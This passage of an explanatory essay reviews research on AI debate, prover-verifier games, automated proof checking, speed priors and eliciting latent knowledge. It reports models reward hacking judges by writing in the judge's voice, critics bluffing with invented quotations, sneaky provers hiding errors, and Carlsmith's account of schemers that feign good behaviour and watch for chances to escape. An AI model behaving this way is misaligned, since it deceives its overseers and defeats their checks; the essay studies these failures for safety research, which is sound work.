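A model trained on another model's verdicts can learn to get higher scores without doing the task better, a problem called reward hacking. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports an example in which the model had no opponent. Qwen3 models were trained on school mathematics problems and rewarded by a judge that had no answer key. The judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20 per cent.

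Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested at Google DeepMind whether adding a critic prevents reward hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model (Alice) wrote a solution, and her reward was the fraction of the judge's eight verdicts in her favor. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who attacked the solution and was rewarded with the fraction of verdicts against Alice. The researchers used the correct answers only for evaluation, not for training.

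In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to write comments in the judge's voice, which appeared in about 90 per cent of her solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training. With Bob in the game, she didn't learn these tricks, and her accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than the baseline's, at 74.7 per cent against 72.6. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The stable accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

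The change in Bob's behavior is the more interesting result for honest play. At first he often conceded when Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because his reward depended on attacking. Bob is the dishonest side when Alice is right, and he had easy ways to win. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote ever longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge preferred long texts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players.

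They restrained Bob by limiting his critiques to between 50 and 150 words. This kept the game balanced, but it can leave an honest Bob without enough space to explain a subtle error, while barely restricting a dishonest Bob, who can make a false accusation in one sentence.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also tested, in effect, whether knowing the truth is enough to convince the judge. They trained Bob with the correct answers in two ways, on solutions from an Alice who was no longer being trained. When Bob only had to classify solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it accurately. When he had to convince the judge of the right verdict, he improved very slowly. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or its verdicts too noisy. Either way, Bob needed the extra training to get the judge to agree with him. None of the theorems about honest debaters count this training, because they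 assume a judge who rules correctly on the small question at the end.

Bluffing became a bigger problem with a weaker judge. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its answers to under fifty words, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge and a single critique. Earlier experiments found that extra rounds add nothing, but they didn't train a critic until it lied well. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also saw no benefit from the reply when the judge was stronger. With a weak judge and a critic trained to lie well, an honest Alice can use one more speech to counter a lie that takes little computation.

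Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and got a less encouraging result. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The model could already solve most of the problems at the start, and Wells and colleagues capped its private reasoning at 768 tokens, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think was meant to leave it some room to improve. The cap limited computation, but it applied to the one model that played both solver and critic.

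### What equal budgets leave out

Almost all of these results come from games between two equally equipped sides, usually copies of one model with the same number of drafts or training steps. They can show that doubling both budgets favours the honest side but, like the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, they can't show what happens when only one side's budget changes.

The questions also require little searching. A debater reads the whole story in one pass and can find the right quotation by looking through the same few thousand words again. Khan and colleagues selected questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. These debates involve nothing like the search for a factor of a 600-digit number or for one bad claim among a million.

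Mathematics is harder, but the judge in the Google DeepMind experiments ruled only on Alice's final answer, not on her reasoning. The answer may be right even if Bob finds a bad step, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues say this removes some of the advantage debate has in theory, where the judge checks only one small step.

Difficult questions with reliable answers are hard to find. *When does debate help a weak judge*, an update on the work by Elasky and colleagues, lists datasets they had to abandon because the machine-made answer keys were often wrong, and others that current models already solve almost completely. Datasets on which every debater immediately finds every flaw can't be used to measure how much computation it takes to find flaws.

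### Giving each side its own budget

A test of honest overhead would change one side's budget while holding the other's fixed. The tournament by Khan and colleagues comes closest, because debaters with different amounts of search played each other and got separate ratings for honest and dishonest play. On the Elo scale, an honest debater with h drafts beats a liar with l drafts with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((L − H)/400)),

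where H is the honest debater's rating with h drafts and L is the liar's rating with l drafts. If researchers measured both ratings at several budgets, they could read off how many drafts the honest side needs to keep its lead.

In an example with invented numbers, the honest side is rated 60 points above the liar when both have one draft, so it wins 59 per cent of debates. Each doubling of the drafts adds 30 points to the honest rating and 20 to the liar's. A liar with 64 drafts has doubled six times and gained 120 points. The honest side needs four doublings, or 16 drafts, to restore its lead, so its overhead relative to the liar is 16/64, or 0.25. If the two gains are swapped, the liar gains 180 points from 64 drafts, and the honest side needs nine doublings, or 512 drafts, which is an overhead of 8.

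| Liar's drafts | Honest drafts needed, if search helps honesty more | Honest drafts needed, if search helps lying more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 16 | 512 |
| 4,096 | 256 | 262,144 |

In the right-hand column, the overhead grows with the liar's budget, from 8 to 64. The results of Khan and colleagues on hidden stories point towards the middle column. The flat trend that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found on tasks with nothing hidden would put the two gains about level, with an overhead near 1. Neither study measured these quantities, because much of the difference in ratings came from better models rather than more drafts. The straight lines also can't continue indefinitely. If the honest side's rating levels off at 16 drafts while the liar's keeps rising, no number of drafts would let the honest side keep up.

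Arcadia Alignment's 2026 research post *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* uses a design that would suit such a test. As a stand-in for training, it uses a nested best-of-N procedure in which the search over proposals takes the critic's own search into account. A researcher can therefore set the number of proposals and the number of critiques separately. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic improved it little further. If this held on harder problems, it would suggest that honest play needs less extra compute, since the critic would not need extra search. But the result may only mean that the flaws were easy to find.

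So the test also has to vary how hard the flaw is to find, while keeping the judge's work the same. Researchers could do this by planting a bug in a program. Suppose Alice adds one line that makes the program fail when the cryptographic hash of the input ends in ten zeros in binary. Bob has to show the judge an input that triggers the failure, and he needs about 1,000 tries on average to find one. With twenty zeros, he needs about a million. Alice's work is the same in both cases, and the judge still runs the program once. Researchers could then see whether language-model critics do better than blind search, and how fast the computation they need grows as the bug gets harder to find.

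Experiments that measure the extra computation needed for honest play would also have to count all the tokens each side generates, including drafts that nobody reads. The existing experiments limit the words that the judge reads, but the debaters' private reasoning before a speech can be much longer, and an honest critic checking a proof may need more of it than a liar making an accusation.

Giving the two debaters different training budgets is harder than giving them different search budgets. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues pitted versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training against each other to check whether both sides were still learning, but the versions were only 5 per cent of the run apart. Comparing an early Bob with a late Alice would show how much training one side needs to make up for the other's. Giving one side more training throughout would require a separate model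 for each role, which, as they point out, doubles the memory the models take up.

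## Proof writers trained against proof checkers

Work on mathematical proofs records computation better than the debate experiments do. Since 2024, several groups have built systems in which one model writes solutions and another looks for errors, and some have published how many solutions and checks they ran per problem. These systems aren't debates, because the checker usually gets no reward for discrediting a good solution, but they show what an honest writer gives up to make its solutions checkable and how the computation divides between writing and checking.

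### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

In a prover–verifier game, a strong but untrusted model (the prover) tries to convince a weaker one (the verifier) that its answer is right. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced the game and found that it has desirable equilibria if the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds. In prover–estimator debate, the prover commits first.

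Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*) played the game at OpenAI with GPT-4-family models, on grade-school word problems with known answers. One model played both provers, earning a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions as the helpful prover and with wrong solutions as the sneaky prover.

In each round of training, the researchers first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using samples from the provers of earlier rounds. They then froze the verifier and trained the prover against it, until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. For the next round, they reset both models to their initial weights and added the latest prover's solutions to the verifier's training data.

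In early rounds, the sneaky prover fooled the checker with solutions full of obvious mistakes. Later it needed more training to find a wrong solution that fooled the checker, and its errors became harder to see. In one late example, two people have 1,150 square feet of wall to paint, and a gallon covers 400. The solution is clear and well organised, but it gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three.

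A larger verifier also made lying harder. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, none of these attacks succeeded after the first round, even with 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack still worked until the fifth and last round. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute rewarded gibberish. But a verifier with as much compute as the prover didn't become more robust, and the solutions were hard to read.

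To test whether this helped people, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. A prover trained only to get the right answer had become hard to follow, often solving a problem in several ways at once, and the contractors judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately than the untrained model's. The helpful prover solved more problems than the untrained model, and people could check its solutions just as well as the untrained model's. There is weaker evidence that people also find the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge. It comes from a pilot study with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

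### The price of being readable

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the other.

Here the honest prover loses accuracy instead of taking extra steps. If repeated attempts were independent, a prover with 60 per cent accuracy would need an average of 1.67 attempts per correct answer, about a third more than the 1.25 needed by a prover with 80 per cent accuracy. But a model that fails a problem once often fails it again, so extra attempts would probably recover only part of the lost accuracy.

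Much of the tax may come from the training method. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to make its working readable, and suggested that it might be better to let one model work without that constraint and have a second write up the result. Kim and Lee tried this with small models. They trained a solver for accuracy, froze it, and trained a translator to turn its solutions into ones that a weaker verifier could check.

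The solver got 57.0 per cent of test problems right, and its translated solutions were right 56.9 per cent of the time. A single prover that Kim and Lee trained in roughly the original way got only 22.3 per cent, which they suspect was partly because it couldn't reason privately before writing its solution. The solver and the translator could each write up to 2,048 tokens, so if both use their full allowance, adding the translator doubles the number of tokens written.

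Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Grade-school problems also have short solutions that anyone can follow, but a shortcut like the physicist's habit of thinking about energy may have no such equivalent.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Both of these experiments graded the final answer, which doesn't work for proofs because a proof problem often has no final answer, and a model can reach a correct one by faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to grade written proofs. It gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

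Like the critics in Google DeepMind's debate training, the verifier could still invent flaws, as long as it gave a bad proof the right score. Shao and colleagues addressed this with a third model, the meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgment. The average rating of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

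The proof generator must write a proof and then grade it. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-assessment. The table assumes the meta-verifier finds nothing else wrong with the self-assessment.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
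| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that can't solve a problem therefore earns 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for bluffing. This implements the reward for admitting ignorance that Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018. The verifier checks the admission by looking for the flaw.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder for mathematicians to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. They ran many independent checks on each new proof and had the meta-verifier review every reported flaw. A proof got a low score if enough checks reported flaws that the meta-verifier confirmed, and a score of 1 if no check found a genuine flaw. People did none of the labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the labels agreed well with expert judgments in spot checks.

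A label of 1 means only that many checks found no flaw. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw, a flawed proof passes 64 checks less than 4 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in a million, as it is for a random guess in Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments, the proof passes 99.99 per cent of the time and is then used in training as an example of a correct proof.

### How much computation goes into checking

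For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 checks. It then takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of the criticisms and writes 512 revised proofs. If these also get 64 checks each, one round of revision takes 32,768 checks, and the full 16 rounds take more than half a million per problem. The search stops early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

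With this search, the system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs. Shao and colleagues don't say how many tokens the system used for writing and how many for checking.

A similarly designed NVIDIA system allows a rough estimate of the compute involved. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that three versions of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model scored 30 of 42 points at IMO 2026, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The first round produced up to 384 proofs per problem and checked each proof 16 times. The whole run took 2.31 billion tokens and about 4,800 GPU-hours.

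The system solved three of the problems in the first round, using 218, 231 and 253 million tokens for writing and checking combined. On 30 separate practice problems, writing 384 proofs for each problem took about 89 million tokens on average. If writing the contest proofs took as many tokens, checking used about 1.4 to 1.8 times as much computation as writing, and each check took around 24,000 tokens, about a tenth of what it took to write a proof. At the same rate, DeepSeekMath-V2's 64 checks per proof would use about six times as much computation as the writing. These estimates are rough because the contest problems may have been easier than the practice problems, and the system stopped asking a model for more proofs once one of its proofs had passed.

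Both ratios are below the factor of ten in Brandolini's law, and most of the checking isn't spent on refuting nonsense. In some tests, Moshkov and colleagues checked each proof up to 64 times but stopped once eight checks had found fault with it, so an obviously bad proof needed about eight checks and a correct one needed all 64.

Developers can also move some of this work into training. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a generator was trained to revise its answers using a verifier's feedback, and its first attempts improved even without a verifier present.

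### Correct proofs that fail the check

Strict checking also rejects correct proofs, and the writer then has to generate new ones. Moshkov and colleagues measured both kinds of error on 300 proofs, with a jury of three models from other companies deciding which proofs were correct. The last two columns of the table give the average number of proofs a writer would need to get one accepted if every proof had the same chance, calculated as the reciprocal of the acceptance rate.

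| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Correct proofs per acceptance | Wrong proofs per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 8 of 8 checks | 31.6% | 22.8% | 1.3 | 3 |
| Two trained models, 12 of 16 checks | 25.4% | 30.9% | 1.4 | 4 |
| Two trained models, 14 of 16 checks | 17.0% | 59.4% | 2.5 | 6 |
| Two trained models, 16 of 16 checks | 1.1% | 81.3% | 5.3 | about 90 |

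The contest system used the last rule. Tightening the rule from 12 checks to 16 raises the honest writer's overhead, relative to having no checker, from 1.4 to 5.3. But it also raises the number of proofs a liar needs from 4 to about 90, so the ratio of the honest writer's compute to the liar's falls from about 0.37 to 0.06.

These figures overstate the extra compute an honest writer needs in practice, because the system keeps rejected proofs in its pool and can revise them. Moshkov and colleagues also chose many difficult proofs for the test, so the rates are useful for comparing the rules but don't describe a typical batch.

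The estimate of the liar's computation is probably too high as well, because some wrong proofs are more likely to pass than others. One of the two wrong proofs that passed got full marks in all 24 checks by the three Nemotron models, although a counterexample refutes its conclusion. Nobody had trained the writer to produce such proofs. Training that rewarded a writer only for passing would favor them, and once the writer found a reliable kind, it would need one attempt instead of 90.

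More checks by similar models may not help with such proofs. In the contest, the system's own checks and the outside jury both estimated a total of about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the submitted proofs earned one point each.

Reducing the number of checks also hurts the honest side. In another test, Moshkov and colleagues gave each early proof three checks instead of 64 and kept the best 32. In 44 per cent of the problems, this threw away the early proof that the full system had later revised into an accepted one. Human experts graded 14 of those accepted proofs and found 13 fully correct.

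### Longer proofs

The amount a checker reads grows in proportion to the proof's length if it reads the proof once, but with the square of the length if it rereads the whole proof to check each step. With rereading, checking a 10-step proof means reading 100 steps in total, and checking a 1,000-step proof means reading a million.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, avoid this by having a model rewrite the proof as short modules. Each module states what it assumes, what it concludes and why, and the checker sees only that module and the statements it relies on. If each check covers three modules' worth of text, checking 1,000 modules means reading 3,000 modules' worth. They prove that the text per check needn't grow with the proof, provided the modules are short and not deeply nested. Their measurements on competition proofs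 agree with this.

Checking this way keeps the compute needed for long proofs manageable, but the checker still misses errors. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, the modular method found more of the known errors than a model reading the whole paper, but both missed roughly 40 per cent after eight runs. On 16 research-level proofs refereed by mathematicians, one modular run found 66 per cent of the errors, compared with 54 per cent for reading the whole proof. Further runs raised the modular figure to 71 per cent and hardly changed the whole-proof figure.

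The gain depends on rewriting as well as splitting. When Barkallah and colleagues had a model check the original steps one at a time, it needed about 56 calls per solution to find as many errors as a single reading of the whole solution.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares two ways of using about 128,000 tokens to check one solution to a Putnam problem. With both methods limited to wrongly rejecting 5 per cent of correct solutions, voting among repeated judgments caught 41.4 per cent of wrong solutions. Splitting the solution into parts, proposing specific errors and testing each one caught 86.2 per cent, or 94.8 per cent with a model trained for the testing step. The second method divides the work much as Bob and the judge do in a debate.

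### What a formal checker removes

Most of these checks are unnecessary if the writer uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean rejects a proof with a false step, however well hidden, so nobody has to search for the flaw. A critic also can't win by inventing one. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) allows the model up to 16,384 tokens per attempt and the computer 120 seconds to check the result.

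This stops Alice's bluff about the 600-digit number at once, even if Bob doesn't know which interval contains a factor. She has to prove any claim that an interval contains no factor, and no such proof exists for the interval that does contain one.

Writing the proof still takes computation, and writing it in a formal language takes more. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a system that by default allows two correction attempts per pass and up to 32 passes. If the proof still fails, the system breaks the theorem into smaller ones and starts again on each. A failed attempt doesn't show that the theorem is false, so an honest Alice who can't find a formal proof gets no credit for being right. Barkallah and colleagues note that translating a result in research mathematics into a formal language can take experts months or years, even with help from AI.

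A formal checker also can't verify that the theorem matches the user's question. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, the checker puts the original statement back before testing each proof, so the model can't prove something easier instead. This works because the dataset already contains the formal statement. For a new question, somebody has to write that statement and make sure it has the intended meaning, which again requires human judgment.

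One way to use formal checking more widely is to use it only in training. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, then trained verifiers on the labels. The verifiers read ordinary proofs directly, so their users don't have to formalise anything. Unlike Lean, they can't guarantee that a proof is correct, and because the wrong steps in their training data were a model's own mistakes, they may not recognise errors designed to mislead.

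The correctness of an ordinary written proof is less clear-cut than that of a Lean proof. Barkallah and colleagues built their set of refereed proofs from 39 AI-written solutions. They dropped one of the four AI systems because its solutions had too many errors, then kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 16. It is harder still to settle whether a caffeine study has a clear methodological flaw. A program can recompute the study's averages, but if two reviewers disagree about whether the sample was too small, there is no false step for the program to find.

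## Speed priors, and the honest answer that takes longer to compute

NVIDIA's contest run used 2.31 billion tokens on six mathematics problems, and a developer who pays for that much computation has good reason to train models to use less. One simple way is to subtract a little reward for every unit of computation. But if a model can get nearly the same reward by bluffing as by working out the answer, and bluffing takes far less computation, this penalty may make bluffing the more rewarding strategy.

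Some alignment researchers have proposed the same penalty on computation as a safety measure, because they expected a deceptive model to need more computation than an honest one. Whether they are right depends on what the honest model has to compute.

### A prior that favours quick computations

A prior is the probability someone gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for predicting sequences of symbols. It favours sequences that a short computer program can produce but ignores running time, so a ten-line program that needs a trillion years to print its output counts as much as one that finishes in a second. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that Solomonoff's prior therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

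His alternative starts from a postulate: the total probability of everything that no method can compute within t steps should be at most inversely proportional to t. If t grows a thousandfold, the limit on that total falls to a thousandth. Schmidhuber's earlier *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* contains the construction. A procedure runs all possible programs in phases, where each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and gets half the probability:

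S(x) = ½ S₁(x) + ¼ S₂(x) + ⅛ S₃(x) + …

Here Sᵢ(x) is the probability that a program written at random, bit by bit, produces an output beginning with x during phase i. A program that needs twice as many steps first finishes one phase later, so it contributes half as much to the sum. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber described this as a prior based on the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest.

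Nobody could train a large model with the speed prior itself. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) proposes a variant and proves results about it, but computing this variant takes doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps. That is about four billion steps for n = 5 and a 309-digit number of steps for n = 10.

Penalizing computation in training is a crude substitute for Schmidhuber's speed prior. The developer subtracts λ times the computation used from the reward, so training prefers the quicker of two policies that earn equal rewards before the penalty. This penalizes long computations much more severely than the speed prior does. If the chance that training settles on a policy halves with every 1,000 tokens the policy adds, going from 1,000 tokens to 11,000 makes the policy 1,024 times less likely. Under the speed prior,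 it would become only 11 times less likely.

A speed prior also needs a definition of computation. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a forum post, distinguishes the number of steps a network takes on an average input from the number of gates and wires in an equivalent circuit. A standard neural network performs the same operations on every input, so penalizing its running time changes nothing unless the network can decide when to stop. A language model can do this by writing fewer tokens before it answers.

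### Two reporters for one model

The proposal to use such a penalty to favour honesty comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. The report describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor in the system works out what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good.

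Some sequences look good only because somebody has put a screen in front of the camera. The predictor has to represent the screen in its internal state to predict the picture. So the developers train a second model, the reporter, to read this state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on situations that people understand well enough to know the right answer. Friedl and four co-authors (2026) have since stated the problem formally, using diagrams of which variables influence which, and define an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs.

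Two very different reporters would pass this training. Christiano and colleagues call one the direct translator. It finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. If a robber has replaced the diamond with a picture, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

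Christiano and colleagues hoped that a penalty on computation would favor the translator over the simulator. To answer even one question, the simulator has to reproduce all the reasoning a person would do about the video. The translator seems to need only to look something up, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on. In their pseudocode, the reporter's training loss is its error on the questions plus λ times its running time, with λ = 0.1 as an example.

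This fails if the predictor is very large. The simulator's work depends on how people think, so it doesn't grow with the predictor. But as the predictor grows, the translator may have to combine more of the predictor's variables to answer a question about one diamond. If there are 10¹³ of them, even a trivial operation on each takes a lot of computation. The honest reporter is then slower, so the penalty on computation selects the simulator.

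Christiano and colleagues work through a small example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each block of 1000 by 1000, and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move diagonally. To tell whether an object is at a certain place, the translator must compare the grid with the object's pattern cell by cell, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The simulator reasons from the coarse counts, and Christiano and colleagues assume that its work grows more slowly.

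Suppose, with invented numbers, that the translator needs n steps for a pattern of n cells and the simulator needs 1,000 × √n. For a pattern of 25 cells, the translator takes 25 steps and the simulator 5,000. At a million cells they take the same number of steps. At ten billion cells the translator takes ten billion steps and the simulator 100 million, so the honest answer takes a hundred times longer to compute.

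Debate has the same difficulty when an honest debater has to justify a learned shortcut to a person. In the earlier example, 1,000 shortcuts took a million steps to spell out. In both cases the honest side has to translate from a way of thinking that people don't share, and the translation takes longer the more that way of thinking differs from theirs.

The counterexample isn't decisive, because it assumes that the human reasoning in the training questions is easy enough for the simulator to reproduce with a fixed amount of computation. If the questions required harder inferences, the translator might save computation by reusing what the predictor had already inferred, and the saving could grow with the size of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever set of training questions that would make honest translation faster than simulation.

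### Giving the simulator more to do

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also looks for ways to make the simulator's task longer. One idea is to penalize the reporter for all the computation that went into the parts of the predictor it reads. A translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes it, but a simulator has to wait for the rest of the video. The robber's fake screen might rip an hour later and reveal the theft.

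But the simulator can stop early too. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, and then decides whether to steal the diamond. Before the robber decides, it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be stolen. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will stay or that people will think so never has to wait longer than one that must answer truthfully.

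Another idea was to compare a reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose the vault stops a robber 1 per cent of the time, and some harmless-looking action leads to tampering in 49 per cent of cases, though people think it does so in 1 per cent. The diamond then looks safe in about half of the cases. The translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of them, a safe diamond in 1 per cent, and both in 0.5 per cent, as expected if the two are independent. The simulator can't explain why the diamond looks safe so often, so it attributes these cases equally to both causes. It reports tampering in 25 per cent of cases, a safe diamond in 25 per cent, and both in only 0.5 per cent, when independent events would coincide in about 6 per cent. A person who compared many answers could notice that the simulator reports tampering and a safe diamond together much less often than chance would predict.

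This resembles the hope of Irving and colleagues that each new lie gives a debater more to keep consistent. To hide the pattern, the simulator has to learn in which direction people's expectations are wrong, and it would lose its speed advantage if it had to run the huge predictor repeatedly to find out. Christiano and colleagues found a way for it to cheat with less computation. If the human model of the world has N variables and the predictor has 10¹² × N, a model with 2N variables might reveal most of the human errors, and the simulator could run that model many times with less computation than one honest translation takes.

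The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the report, describes a cheating reporter that uses the predictor's state only as a source of randomness. It picks one possible world that fits what a person would see and describes that world. When the simulator is much faster than the translator, this reporter is also faster than the translator.

### Does deception take longer?

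The human simulator's only aim is to give the answers a person would give, so it isn't hiding anything. Other researchers have considered a more calculating model, which Carlsmith calls a schemer, that behaves well in training in order to survive it and gain power later. His *Scheming AIs* (2023) puts the probability of getting a schemer at about 25 per cent if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme.

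A schemer has to do some reasoning that an honest model can skip. It has to work out that doing well in training now serves its distant goal. It has to keep checking whether it can escape or take over yet, while its overseers may be setting traps for it. If it sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to invent cover stories and keep them consistent. Carlsmith compares this with a murder inquiry, where an innocent person only has to remember what they were doing that night, while the murderer has to invent a story that fits everything else.

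He estimates that the extra reasoning takes only about 0.1 per cent of a network's computation, assuming the network performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input and deciding to do well in training takes at least ten of them. An honest model may need a more complicated goal, but he thinks storing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the network's parameters, or 0.0001 per cent. He concludes that the extra reasoning is probably the larger handicap, though he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

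The figure of 0.1 per cent depends on the schemer working out its strategy again on every input and doing nothing useful meanwhile. A model could store the conclusion "do well in training" and reuse it, or do the reasoning in parallel with its task. The results of checking for opportunities are harder to reuse, because the situation keeps changing, but a schemer much more capable than its overseers might find even the checking easy. Carlsmith also doubts that training is precise enough to respond to such differences, which could be smaller than the effect of stopping training a little earlier or allowing a slightly longer scratchpad.

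Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, accepts that deceptive models are slower but doesn't think developers can exploit this. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* summarizes his argument that a training method biased strongly enough towards low computation would produce models that can't compete with others. Carlsmith shares some of this worry. Developers could put models under time pressure or limit their private reasoning, but he notes that at some point this amounts to using less capable models.

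A more ambitious hope, stated as a conjecture in *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, is that the fastest program for a task is never deceptive unless the task itself requires deception. The intuition is that the fastest program does no unnecessary computation, so it wouldn't include reasoning about how to fool its overseers.

Hubinger has argued against the conjecture. If the tasks are very varied, for example "here are some labelled pictures, now label this one" with different pictures each time, the quickest way to do all of them may be to search for a model that fits the examples and run it. The search is fast, but nothing makes it look for the fastest model. It will probably take the simplest model it finds, and if the simplest models for some task are deceptive, the fastest program runs a deceptive model on that task. Critics replied that the fastest program could contain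 good rules of thumb for each task instead of searching. Hubinger answered that a store of ready-made solutions grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure takes about the same time for each. The dispute is unsettled, and *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* doesn't fully accept Hubinger's proof.

A debater who bluffs needs none of this extra computation. When Alice bluffs about the 600-digit number, she has no secret plan to conceal and needs no cover story for her few lines of text. So even if scheming is slow, a penalty on computation could favour the bluffing debater over the honest one.

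### When a charge for computation favours honesty

The arguments above all compare a reward with a charge, and simple algebra shows when honesty wins. The algebra is not a result from any of these papers. Let R_h be the average reward for honest play and C_h the computation it takes, and let R_d and C_d be the same quantities for the best dishonest alternative. With a charge of λ per unit of computation, training prefers honesty if

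R_h − λC_h > R_d − λC_d, or equivalently R_h − R_d > λ(C_h − C_d).

The extra reward for honesty has to exceed the charge for the extra computation.

For the two reporters, the left side is zero, because both answer every training question correctly. The sign of C_h − C_d therefore decides between them, in principle even when λ is tiny. This is why the counterexample with the huge predictor is so damaging. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the left side becomes negative, since the simulator copies the mistakes and the translator doesn't. Suppose one answer in a million is wrong and a reporter loses a point each time it disagrees with a training answer. The translator is then a millionth of a point behind on average, and its computation penalty has to be lower by at least that much. Christiano and colleagues discuss error rates as low as one in a billion, and suggest finding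 the few wrong answers that influence the reporter most and correcting or discarding them.

In a debate, honest play usually earns more and also takes more computation, so there is a highest price that honesty can bear:

λ < (R_h − R_d) / (C_h − C_d).

In doubly-efficient debate with fixed human answers, the honest side always wins. If a win is worth one point, a loss is worth nothing, and the honest side needs 20 million more steps than a liar, a developer can subtract up to one point per 20 million steps before lying scores better. In other protocols, the reward for honesty is much smaller.

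### A price on computation in prover–estimator debate

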